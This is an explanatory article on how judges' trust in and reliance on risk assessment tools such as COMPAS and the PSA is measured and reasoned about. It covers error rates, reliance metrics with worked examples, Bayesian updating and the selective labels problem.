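# Trust in algorithmic decision-support models and how it governs reliance, in individuals and groups

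## Risk tools, trust and reliance

A decision-support model predicts or recommends, while a person makes the final decision. One common kind is the risk assessment tool, which criminal courts in the United States use to score the chance of an outcome such as a new arrest or a missed court date. A judge considers the score along with the rest of the defendant's file. How much the score affects the decision depends partly on how far the judge trusts the tool, and that trust may not match the tool's quality.

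ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported a case in which risk scores may have lengthened a sentence. In February 2013, Paul Zilly came up for sentencing in Barron County, Wisconsin, for the theft of a lawnmower and several tools. His lawyer had agreed to a plea deal in which the prosecutor asked for one year in the county jail, with supervision afterwards. But Judge James Babler had also seen Zilly's scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from the company Northpointe, which rated him at high risk of future violent crime and medium risk of reoffending in general. Babler called the assessment "about as bad as it could be", rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, Tim Brennan, who had helped to create COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, and Babler cut the term to eighteen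 months. Babler said he would probably have given eighteen months in the first place without COMPAS, which implies that the scores had added six months. His later guess is weak evidence, though few judges have said even that much in open court.

### What a tool takes in and puts out

In a 2019 survey cited in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023), close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used a risk tool before trial. Most of these tools use older actuarial methods rather than machine learning, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges. The designers look at past defendants, find which recorded facts were associated with rearrest or missed hearings, and give each fact a weight. A new defendant's score is roughly the sum of the weights that apply.

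The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges see shortly after an arrest, is simple enough to score by hand. It uses nine facts about age, the current charge and criminal history. It gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear and new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent arrest. Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. The defendant has another charge pending, one past misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. The points in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) add up as follows.

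| Fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction, no felony | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| No violence, older missed dates or past incarceration | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result on the report | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

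At age 23, the same record would earn 5 points for new arrest, and the score would drop to 4. Without the pending charge as well, the score would drop to 2. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that each local court system writes its own matrix to turn the scores into suggested release conditions. Some people with low scores are still arrested again. An example in an undated *Public Safety Assessment* leaflet from the same organisation gives a success rate of 85 per cent for a new-arrest score of 2, which means the police arrest about one person in seven again.

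COMPAS uses far more information, drawing its scores from 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Some questions concern the past, such as whether a parent ever went to prison, and others concern attitudes, such as whether a hungry person has a right to steal. Race is not included. Northpointe keeps the exact calculation secret, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct it arrived at something close to another weighted sum. A defendant awaiting trial gets separate scores from 1 to 10 for reoffending, violence and failure to appear.

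The judge has more information than the tool uses. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge has a police officer's sworn account of the incident and, in some cases, a PSA printout with the scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them. The lawyers may add information about the arrest or about the defendant's job, family and years in the area. The judge then chooses between a signature bond (a signed promise to return) and cash bail, and may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

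Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express the difference in symbols. The tool's prediction is f(X), where X stands for the recorded facts. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information missing from the database, such as signs of remorse, and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue. An override (a decision that departs from the recommendation) may well be an improvement if it rests on U, but it may instead rest on ε, and the court record may not show which.

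### Categories and errors

A statistical model usually outputs a probability, and somebody has to decide where "high risk" begins. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The news organisation ProPublica checked the tool against two years of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, counting medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 7,214 people. Of the 3,963 who did not reoffend, 1,282 had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 32 per cent. Of the 3,251 who did, 1,216 had a low score, a false negative rate of 37 per cent. Raising the cutoff to 8 would lower the false positive rate but raise the false negative rate, and no change of cutoff can improve both while the scores stay the same.

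Both kinds of error harm people. Brisha Borden, aged 18, took a child's bicycle and scooter, dropped them when a woman shouted, and received a risk score of 8. The judge raised her bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000, though he could not recall whether the score had influenced him. She spent two nights in jail, and two years later had no new charges. Vernon Prater, who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3 after shoplifting tools. He later broke into a warehouse and stole thousands of dollars' worth of electronics. Whoever sets the cutoff decides how many cases like Borden's to accept in order to prevent one like Prater's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call this a normative choice, because better data would measure the tradeoff more exactly but would not settle which cutoff to choose.

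### How accurate the tools are

Because the error rates depend on the cutoff, researchers mostly report a measure that doesn't need one, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a tool gives a randomly picked person who reoffends a higher score than a randomly picked person who does not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a range of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, which means the tools rank such a pair in the wrong order 27% to 36% of the time.

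People describe these numbers with very different adjectives, so a judge who hears only the adjective learns little about how well a tool predicts. The range comes from *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed eleven studies and found validity typically "good to excellent". Northpointe, in a validation study of its own product, cited a rule of thumb that classes values between 0.60 and 0.70 as low to moderate.

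Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is easier to understand than AUC but also easier to misread. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tested COMPAS on a sample in which 11 per cent of people were rearrested for violence. COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time, but a rule predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence would have been equally accurate. For reoffending of any kind, where the numbers who do and don't reoffend are closer to equal, COMPAS is right about 65 per cent of the time. ProPublica's often-repeated 61 per cent is the share of people with medium or high scores who did reoffend, not the share of all predictions that were correct. AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people, so a tool could have a high AUC while overstating everyone's risk. Few validation studies check whether people with a predicted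 risk of 10 per cent reoffend about 10 per cent of the time.

A better formula may not make risk tools much more accurate. Farič and Bratko (2025), in *Machine bias*, trained several simple models on the Broward data, two of them using only age and prior offences, and all reached 66 or 67 per cent accuracy. They suspect that the data and the problem itself limit accuracy. If so, judges will keep working with tools that are wrong about one time in three, at least while those tools use the kind of information that courts now record.

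### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's 2016 investigation is best known for finding that the scores' errors differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants had a medium or high score, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did, 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score, against 28 per cent of black defendants. Northpointe rejected the analysis and argued that by standard measures the scores worked equally well for both groups. By ProPublica's own counts they nearly did, since 63 per cent of black and 59 per cent of white defendants with higher scores went on to reoffend. Both sides' calculations were correct, but 51 per cent of black defendants reoffended, against 39 per cent of white defendants, and when reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool cannot have the same error rates for both and also make a high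 score equally predictive for both. Farič and Bratko found the same racial pattern of errors in every model they trained, and they point to racial disparities in arrests and sentencing as a likely cause.

Experimenters have used ProPublica's data ever since their release because they cover real defendants with known outcomes. In one study, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed 400 online participants 50 short descriptions each, and the participants averaged 62 per cent accuracy, close to that of COMPAS. But Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had misapplied its cutoff date, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates. Experiments on these data therefore present COMPAS's errors realistically but overstate how often defendants reoffended.

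### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on research about pilots, ship crews and factory operators, is the usual starting point for deciding how much a judge should trust a risk tool. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach their goals when that person is uncertain and stands to lose if the agent fails. A judge can lose either way, by freeing someone dangerous or by jailing someone harmless. Trustworthiness is how reliable the tool actually is for the task at hand. Reliance is behaviour, and a judge relies on the tool when its output shapes the decision, whatever the judge feels about the tool.

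Trust is calibrated when it matches what the tool can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the tool's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also say that a single overall level of trust is often too crude. In Broward County, 61 per cent of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5 per cent of the women did. A judge with well-calibrated trust would therefore give the same label less weight when the defendant was a woman. Lee and See call this specificity, and it is hard for a judge who sees only the word "high" to achieve.

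Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of automation "disuse". Lee and See give an example of misuse: the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew didn't intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned. Parasuraman and Riley say that disuse commonly follows false alarms, which become more frequent when designers ignore how rare the danger is. Predictions of violence can have the same problem. By ProPublica's count, only 20 per cent of the people whom COMPAS marked as likely to commit a violent crime did so. A judge who noticed this might ignore the score altogether, even in cases where it would have helped.

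A judge can rely on a risk tool without trusting it. Suppose a judge thinks the PSA is little better than guesswork, but has thirty hearings to finish before noon and signs the printed recommendation each time. Judge Mark Boessenecker of Napa County, California, comes close to the reverse, trust without reliance. He finds recommendations based on risk assessments helpful for planning probation and treatment, but warns colleagues against letting the score determine who goes to prison. He points out that a man who molested a child every day for a year could be rated low risk because he has a job. A judge may fully believe that prediction and still send the man to prison, since a sentence also serves to punish.

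Self-confidence also affects reliance. Judge John Hurley, who ran most of Broward County's pretrial release hearings, told ProPublica that COMPAS had helped him when he was new, but that with experience he preferred his own judgement and had not relied on it "in a couple years". His trust in COMPAS may not have changed. Lee and See allow for such cases by treating trust as an attitude in a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if time, workload and other constraints permit.

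Researchers do not always separate trust from reliance. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) criticise studies of calibrated trust and studies of appropriate reliance for often using the same measure, which is how often people follow the advice. By that measure, the hurried judge would count as trusting and Boessenecker might count as a sceptic. Benk and Sokol also object that calibration requires a known right answer and fixed goals. This objection applies only partly to recidivism tools, because their predictions can be checked against later arrests, but there is no comparable check on whether a sentence was just.

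### From evidence to outcome

A risk tool's quality affects a defendant only through several steps. The judge has some evidence about the tool, such as a validation study, a run of past cases, a newspaper investigation or a colleague's opinion, and this evidence raises or lowers the judge's trust in it. Trust then influences the decision, as do the judge's workload, self-confidence and everything else in the case file, and the decision affects the defendant and the public. Any of these steps can fail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that even a highly accurate recommendation does little if judges routinely disregard it, and they read the evidence as showing that risk tools have so far had modest effects at most on judges' decisions.

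In principle, the outcome of a decision provides new evidence about the tool, which then informs how much people trust it. In courts this feedback is often missing. Lin and colleagues note that people in most justice settings see outcomes late or never, and detention removes the evidence altogether, because a judge who keeps a high-scoring defendant in jail until trial cannot find out whether that defendant would have committed a crime if released.

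## How reliance is measured

Measuring reliance requires some idea of what the person would have decided without the model. For example, a judge who signs a recommended release order may have followed the recommendation or may have meant to release the defendant anyway, and the signed order looks the same in both cases.

### Judgement before and after advice

Experimenters usually find this out by asking twice. The participant reads a case and gives a first judgement, then sees the model's advice, then gives a final judgement. The design comes from research on human advice, where, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, it goes by the name of the judge-advisor framework. ("Judge" here means whoever makes the decision and has nothing to do with courts.)

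When the advice is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first estimates a defendant's chance of rearrest at 40 per cent, sees the model's estimate of 70, and settles on 55. The participant has moved 15 of the 30 points towards the model's estimate, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the participant ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it fully. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so it cannot capture a participant becoming more certain after seeing that the model's estimate matches their own. It also does not show whether the revision made the estimate more accurate.

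Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people asked for a judgement both before and after seeing advice may cling to their first answer. They also point out that many real decisions involve no separate first judgement. A Dane County judge, for example, receives the PSA printout together with the police officer's account. Records of such hearings can show how often the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation, but not how often the tool changed the judge's mind. Even so, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) asked for a judgement before the advice.

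### One hundred cases

Suppose a participant predicts whether each of 100 defendants will be rearrested, sees a model's yes-or-no prediction for each, and then makes a final prediction. The participant's first predictions are right for 60 defendants and the model's are right for 70. When the two agree, the participant always keeps the first prediction. When they disagree, the participant switches to the model's prediction in 15 of the 25 cases where the model is right and in 6 of the 15 where it is wrong.

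| Before the participant sees the advice | Cases | Final decision matches model | Final decision right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant and model both right | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Only the model right | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Only the participant right | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Neither right | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 81 | 69 |

The common measures for yes-or-no decisions all come from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
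| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement fraction | final decisions that match the model ÷ all decisions | 81/100 = 81% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the model ÷ first judgements that differ from the model | 21/40 = 52.5% |
| Overreliance | wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations | 21/30 = 70% |
| Underreliance | right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations | 10/70 = 14% |
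| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches to a right model ÷ cases where only the model was right | 15/25 = 0.60 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first judgements kept against a wrong model ÷ cases where only the participant was right | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Final accuracy | right final decisions ÷ all decisions | 69/100 = 69% |

The agreement fraction can overstate reliance because it includes cases in which the participant already agreed with the model. In this example it is 81 per cent, but the participant and the model agreed about 60 of the 100 defendants before any advice appeared, so the participant would have scored 60 per cent without looking at the advice. The advice changed the other 21 decisions. A participant who ignored the advice completely would score higher, at 85 per cent, if their first judgements happened to match the model's in 85 cases.

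Agreement also does not show whether the person followed the right recommendations. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formulas, a person who follows 81 of 100 recommendations from a model that is right 70 per cent of the time can be anywhere between 51 and 89 per cent accurate, depending on which 19 they reject.

The overreliance figure has a similar weakness. The participant followed 21 of the model's 30 wrong recommendations, but had already made the same mistake alone in 15 of those cases. The advice turned a right answer into a wrong one only six times. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this difference matters ethically, because talking someone into an error is worse than failing to correct one. They introduced RAIR and RSR to count only the cases where the first judgement and the advice differ. They say that when the two match and the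 person keeps the answer, nobody can objectively tell whether the person relied on the model or on themselves. The final answers cannot show which it was, but RAIR and RSR can miss harm by excluding these cases, since a doubtful participant might have looked at the file again if the model had not confirmed the mistake.

### Reading RAIR and RSR together

A high value on either measure means little without the other. Somebody who always switches to the model has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and somebody who never switches has the reverse. A participant who switched at random would follow right and wrong advice equally often, so the two values would add up to about 1. In the example they add up to 1.20, because the participant accepted 60 per cent of the right advice and 40 per cent of the wrong advice. Switching just as often but at random would have produced a final accuracy of about 65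 per cent, so the participant's ability to tell good advice from bad led to about four more correct decisions.

Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with a model's help. Participants who saw no explanations switched to the model's answer about 30 per cent of the time when it was right (a RAIR of 30 per cent) and 28 per cent of the time when it was wrong (an RSR of 72 per cent). The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but because the two switching rates are so close, it more likely reflects a general reluctance to switch.

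The model was 86 per cent accurate, so a random set of reviews would have contained few wrong recommendations for participants to resist. Schemmer and colleagues therefore chose 16 reviews, of which the model got eight wrong. This makes RSR easier to estimate, but a person who sensibly relied on an 86 per cent accurate model would do badly on such a set. Even then, each participant's RAIR and RSR were probably based on about four cases each, which is enough to compare groups of a hundred people but too few to judge one person.

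Researchers therefore often report several measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR to study how people who overrate their own ability use a model's advice on logic questions. It also measures accuracy on the cases of initial disagreement, which in the example would be 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent. Always following the model would have given 25 out of 40.

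Readers who compare studies also need to check the denominators. Schemmer and colleagues use "overreliance" only for giving up a right first judgement, which happened in 6 of 15 possible cases, or 40 per cent. An appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same six cases by all 40 disagreements and gets 15 per cent, and by its formula underreliance is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. So the participant's main fault is overreliance by the formulas in the table above and underreliance by the formulas in the appendix, though the behaviour is identical. (The appendix also prints the weight of advice upside down, so that ignoring advice altogether would mean dividing by zero.)

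### How much and how well

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person with the model does better than either would alone. A participant who gets 69 of 100 cases right with the model, compared with 60 unaided, still fails this test if the model alone gets 70. The participant may have followed the model too rarely, or about often enough but in the wrong cases, and the scores alone don't show which.

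Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two explanations. They imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the first judgement, the model's recommendation and the case itself, and who must choose between the two answers. Their method scores this imaginary person and the real one on the same scale. With one point for each right decision, the example requires four scores:

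- The baseline, 70, is the best score available to someone who always sides with the same adviser. Here that means always following the model.
- The benchmark, 85, is the score for choosing the better answer in each case, provided the information allows a perfect choice.
- The constrained benchmark, 81, is the best score for someone who follows the model exactly as often as the participant did, in 21 of the 40 disagreements. All 21 would come from the 25 cases where the model is right, giving 45 + 21 + 15.
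- The participant's actual score is 69.

Guo and colleagues then divide each shortfall by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is the most that combining person and model could add:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (85 − 81) ÷ 15 = 0.27

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (81 − 69) ÷ 15 = 0.80

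The participant missed 16 points, 4 by following the model too rarely and 12 by following it in the wrong cases. Urging the participant to trust the model more would recover at most 4 points. To recover the other 12, the participant would need help recognising which recommendations to doubt.

By this method the participant underrelies, because they sided with the model in 21 of the 40 disagreements and the ideal decision-maker would have done so in 25. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest a different rule of thumb, that a person overrelies if they follow a larger share of recommendations than the model gets right. By this rule the participant overrelies, because they followed 81 per cent of recommendations from a model that is right 70 per cent of the time. The rules conflict because of the 15 cases where the participant and the model were both wrong from the start. Schoeffer and colleagues count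 these as recommendations the person should have overridden, whereas Guo and colleagues leave them out because neither available answer was right.

Measuring reliance in points also shows whether it affects the results. If the participant and the model were both guessing, how often the participant followed the model would make no difference to the expected score, but a researcher who looked only at the rate of following might report a serious problem. Points can also reflect how serious each error is. A court that considers a missed violent offence worse than a needless detention could give it a larger penalty, which might change the ideal level of reliance.

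### Good choices with bad outcomes

The benchmark of 85 rests on the assumption that a sufficiently skilled reader of the files could always tell whether the participant or the model was right, which nobody can do with recidivism. Suppose instead that the files contain one useful clue, the defendant's age. Half of the 40 disagreements concern defendants under 25, and the model is right about 16 of these 20. The other half concern older defendants, and the model is right about 9 of those 20. Someone who knew these rates should follow the model for younger defendants and keep their own judgement for older ones. They would be right in 27 of the 40 disagreements (16 + 11), and their final accuracy would be 72 per cent.

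This person has made the best possible choice every time. A researcher who graded the choices by outcome would still record four cases of following wrong advice and nine of rejecting right advice, giving a RAIR of 0.64 and an RSR of 0.73. The participant's scores of 0.60 and 0.60 are far below a perfect score of 1, but much closer to these values, which result from using the available information perfectly.

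Guo and colleagues credit Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld with naming the two approaches, outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. In the first, researchers grade reliance by whether the recommendation proved correct. In the second, they grade it by whether following the recommendation was the better choice given what was known at the time. The second approach is fairer to a judge, who has to decide before anyone knows what the defendant will do. It is also harder to apply, because researchers must estimate how often the model and the person are each right in each kind of case.

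Changing the benchmark can even reverse the conclusion. If age is the only clue, the ideal decision-maker follows the model in 20 of the 40 disagreements, so the participant, with 21, now relies on it slightly too much. This excess accounts for only about a tenth of a case in the three-case shortfall from 72. Nearly all of the shortfall still comes from following the model in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a range for real experiments. The upper estimate treats every case as unique and its outcome as knowable, like the 85 here. The lower estimate groups similar cases and finds the best choice for each group, as the age example does.

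Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, Gagan Bansal's team had given people a model's help with questions from a law school entrance test, and suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they led people to rely on the model too much. The reanalysis found that most of the loss in performance came from people accepting the model's advice on the wrong questions. They did follow the model more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their results very little. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that even choosing perfectly when to follow it would barely have beaten always following it, which left almost no room to measure what human judgement adds.

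The method needs a first judgement, and asking for one may change how people behave. In the third experiment, on predicting rearrest, people who judged first came closer to the ideal level of reliance but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the model. The method also assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people often settle between their own figure and the model's. Benk and Sokol argue that this method, like calibration, needs fixed goals. An experimenter can fix the goal by paying participants for correct predictions of rearrest, but there is no agreed way to score a judge's decision that weighs a defendant's job against a victim's fear.

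### Asking people about trust

The measures so far describe behaviour, but researchers mostly measure trust itself with questionnaires. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." People answered the four consistently (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89, where 1 is the maximum), which suggests that the statements measure a single attitude. But that attitude may not govern what people do. When the researchers added explanations that highlighted informative words in each review, RAIR rose from 30 to 39 per cent, while average trust stayed at about 4.4.

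*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how willing people said they were to rely on an AI system with how often they then followed its advice. People who said they were more willing did tend to follow it more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. When checking the advice, the more willing people made somewhat more use of the system's explanations, while the less willing made more use of the underlying evidence.

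That correlation is too weak for questionnaires to replace measurements of behaviour, though researchers have used the two almost interchangeably. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) surveys earlier experiments, some of which measured willingness to rely by asking people how confident they were in the model, while others counted how often people requested or adopted its advice. Schoeffer and colleagues note that some researchers call reliance a "behavioral trust measure".

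A questionnaire could at least identify someone like the hurried judge, who follows the tool without trusting it. But it usually produces one score for a whole session, so a participant who rates the model 5 out of 7 may have followed it in the 21 best cases or the 21 worst. Researchers therefore need both kinds of measure to learn whether trust causes reliance, and they also need the correct answers to judge whether the reliance was appropriate.

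### What published studies measure

Raees and Papangelis examined how far researchers distinguish between these things. They screened 729 search results and kept 22 experiments, published between 2020 and 2025, that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. They excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the 22 are among the more careful studies in the field.

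Even these studies measured reliance in different ways. Ten looked only at whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which also considers people's initial judgement. The remaining two measured whether the technology's influence had made people's decisions better or worse, which again includes cases where the person and the model agreed from the start. In the example, both were wrong about 15 defendants. The first approach would class all 15 as overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' approach would not count them.

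The most common measure was final accuracy, used in 16 studies. Thirteen studies reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance, which could make people seem too trusting merely because fewer researchers looked for underreliance. Eight reported agreement and eight reported switching. Raees and Papangelis class both as measures of reliance rather than appropriate reliance, because neither accounts for whether the advice was right. They conclude that researchers often confuse the two, and use "appropriate reliance" interchangeably with "appropriate trust". They think trust ratings do not show whether people can tell good advice from bad. Someone may trust a system highly mainly because it tends to agree with them.

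The review also shows that most of this evidence comes from settings very different from a courtroom. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, mostly paid online workers, and seven used simulated advice instead of a working model. Most measured reliance in a single session, so they cannot show how it changes as people gain experience with a model. Only one of the 22, by Chiang and colleagues, was about recidivism.

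## What a model's past errors can tell an observer

Researchers need a standard for judging whether people react too strongly or too weakly to a model's errors. Bayesian statistics offers one by describing how a careful observer would react. The observer starts with a belief about the model's accuracy and revises it after seeing whether each prediction was right.

### Learning from a track record

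Suppose an observer knows nothing about a model and considers every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely, a starting belief that statisticians call a uniform prior. The observer then learns that the model was right about 5 of 8 defendants. If its true accuracy were x, the chance of that record would be proportional to x⁵(1 − x)³. Because the prior is flat, the observer's new belief has the same shape. It is a beta distribution, written Beta(6, 4), where the two numbers are one more than the counts of right and wrong predictions. Its average gives the estimate:

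estimated accuracy = (right predictions + 1) ÷ (all predictions + 2) = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60

An observer who has seen a model get 5 of 8 cases right knows little about its accuracy. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 30 to 86 per cent, and there is about one chance in four that the model is no better than a coin toss. With 50 right out of 80, the interval would narrow to roughly 52 to 72 per cent, which is still too wide to separate a model that is 60 per cent accurate from one that is 70 per cent accurate. With 500 right out of 800, it would be 59 to 66 per cent.

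A judge can start from validation studies, but local defendants may differ from the ones studied. A cautious judge might therefore give COMPAS's 65 per cent accuracy in Broward County only as much weight as 100 cases of their own, 65 of them predicted correctly. One new error would then lower the judge's estimate from 0.650 to 0.644. For the observer with a uniform prior, an error in the first case lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.33. The same error can therefore justify a large loss of trust for the observer but almost none for the judge. If the model's accuracy stays constant, the order of the results shouldn't affect either person's final estimate, so an error in the first case should count as much as one in the eighth.

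### When person and model disagree

Even a precise estimate of the model's accuracy doesn't tell a person whether to follow it, because that also depends on how accurate the person is. The choice only arises when the two disagree. On a yes-or-no question, a disagreement means that exactly one of them is right. Let m be the model's accuracy and h the person's, and suppose that their errors are independent. The model alone is right with probability m(1 − h), and the person alone with probability (1 − m)h, so

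chance that the model is right, given a disagreement = m(1 − h) ÷ [m(1 − h) + (1 − m)h]

With m = 0.7 and h = 0.6, the chance that the model is right in a disagreement is 0.28 ÷ 0.46, or 0.61. The person should side with the model, but will be wrong to do so in about four disagreements out of ten. An observer who has seen only the record of 5 in 8, and whose own accuracy is 0.6, has no reason to prefer either answer, because the formula gives exactly 0.50. If the model's true accuracy were at the bottom of the observer's interval, the chance would be 0.22, and at the top it would be 0.80.

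Independence is a strong assumption for a judge and a risk tool, since both use the same criminal history and may get the same unusual cases wrong. Shared errors reduce the number of disagreements, but the model is right in a larger share of those that remain. In the earlier example of one hundred cases, which had the same two accuracies, person and model were both wrong 15 times, rather than the 12 expected under independence. They therefore disagreed 40 times rather than 46, and the model was right in 62.5 per cent of those disagreements.

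The formula also treats the person as equally accurate in every case. Guo and colleagues distinguish a belief about how often the model is right in general from a belief about whether it is right this time, given everything in the file. A track record provides only the first. Suppose the judge has information that the model lacks and is right 85 per cent of the time in cases like this one. The chance that the model is right then falls to 29 per cent, and the judge should override it. This holds only if the 85 per cent figure is accurate, which the judge can't know without checking past overrides against outcomes.

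### How much risk justifies detention

A prediction that is probably right may still be a bad reason to detain somebody, because the two kinds of error differ in cost. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, set the cost of a false negative at 1 and let the cost of a false positive vary. Call the second cost c. If p is the chance that a defendant will reoffend when released, then releasing has an expected cost of p and detaining has an expected cost of c(1 − p). Detention is the cheaper choice when

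p > c(1 − p), which is the same as p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold for detention is a 50 per cent risk of reoffending. A judge who thinks that jailing a harmless person is three times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends should detain only above 75 per cent, and one who thinks it is a quarter as bad should detain above 20 per cent. The first judge should release a defendant with a 61 per cent risk, even while accepting the tool's estimate that this person will probably reoffend.

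### Why a court's record misleads

The discussion so far has assumed that the observer learns whether each prediction came true. Courts learn this only for the people they release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering it while advising a company that made small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, repayment records showed whether the borrower defaulted, but the company had no such records for loans that the model would have approved and the officer had refused.

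The missing cases can be numerous. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) reports figures from one jurisdiction where judges chose between releasing defendants without payment and setting money bail. They released 69 per cent without bail, and 45 per cent of the rest eventually got out too. The remaining 17 per cent of all defendants stayed in custody, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released.

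The 17 per cent are also not a random sample. Imagine a tool that labels 40 of 100 defendants high risk, of whom 22 would reoffend if released, and 60 low risk, of whom 12 would. It is right about 70 of them. A judge who detains everyone labelled high risk sees how the tool did only on the other 60, where it appears to be right 80 per cent of the time. All 12 visible errors are people the tool wrongly labelled low risk. The 18 people it wrongly labelled high risk are in jail, where the judge may count them as successes or not count them at all. A judge who learned from this record would conclude that the tool is fairly accurate and, if anything, too lenient. D'Amour points out that in lending, the visible errors cost the lender money, while the invisible ones mostly hurt the applicant. In court, too, the invisible errors hurt the people who were refused release.

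Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that an analyst can't reliably fill the gaps by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts, because judges also detain people for reasons that the database doesn't contain. They describe a better approach by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who used courts' random assignment of cases to judges of differing leniency. Lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would have jailed, so Kleinberg's team could see how such people behave. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers still had to try a range of assumptions. According to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), every method for filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

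Ben-Michael and colleagues instead calculate how much the missing outcomes could matter. They used interim data from an experiment in Dane County that randomly determined whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see it, judge and PSA disagreed 284 times. In 195 of these, the judge chose a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail, so later records show which was right. In the other 89, the judge imposed cash bail against the PSA's recommendation, and it is unknown how many of those people would have offended on a signature bond. The judge was right about those who would have, which could be anywhere from none to all 89. Based on the 943 cases alone, the difference between the judge's and the PSA's error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range 19 percentage points wide. They narrow the range by adding the cases where the judge did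 see the recommendation.

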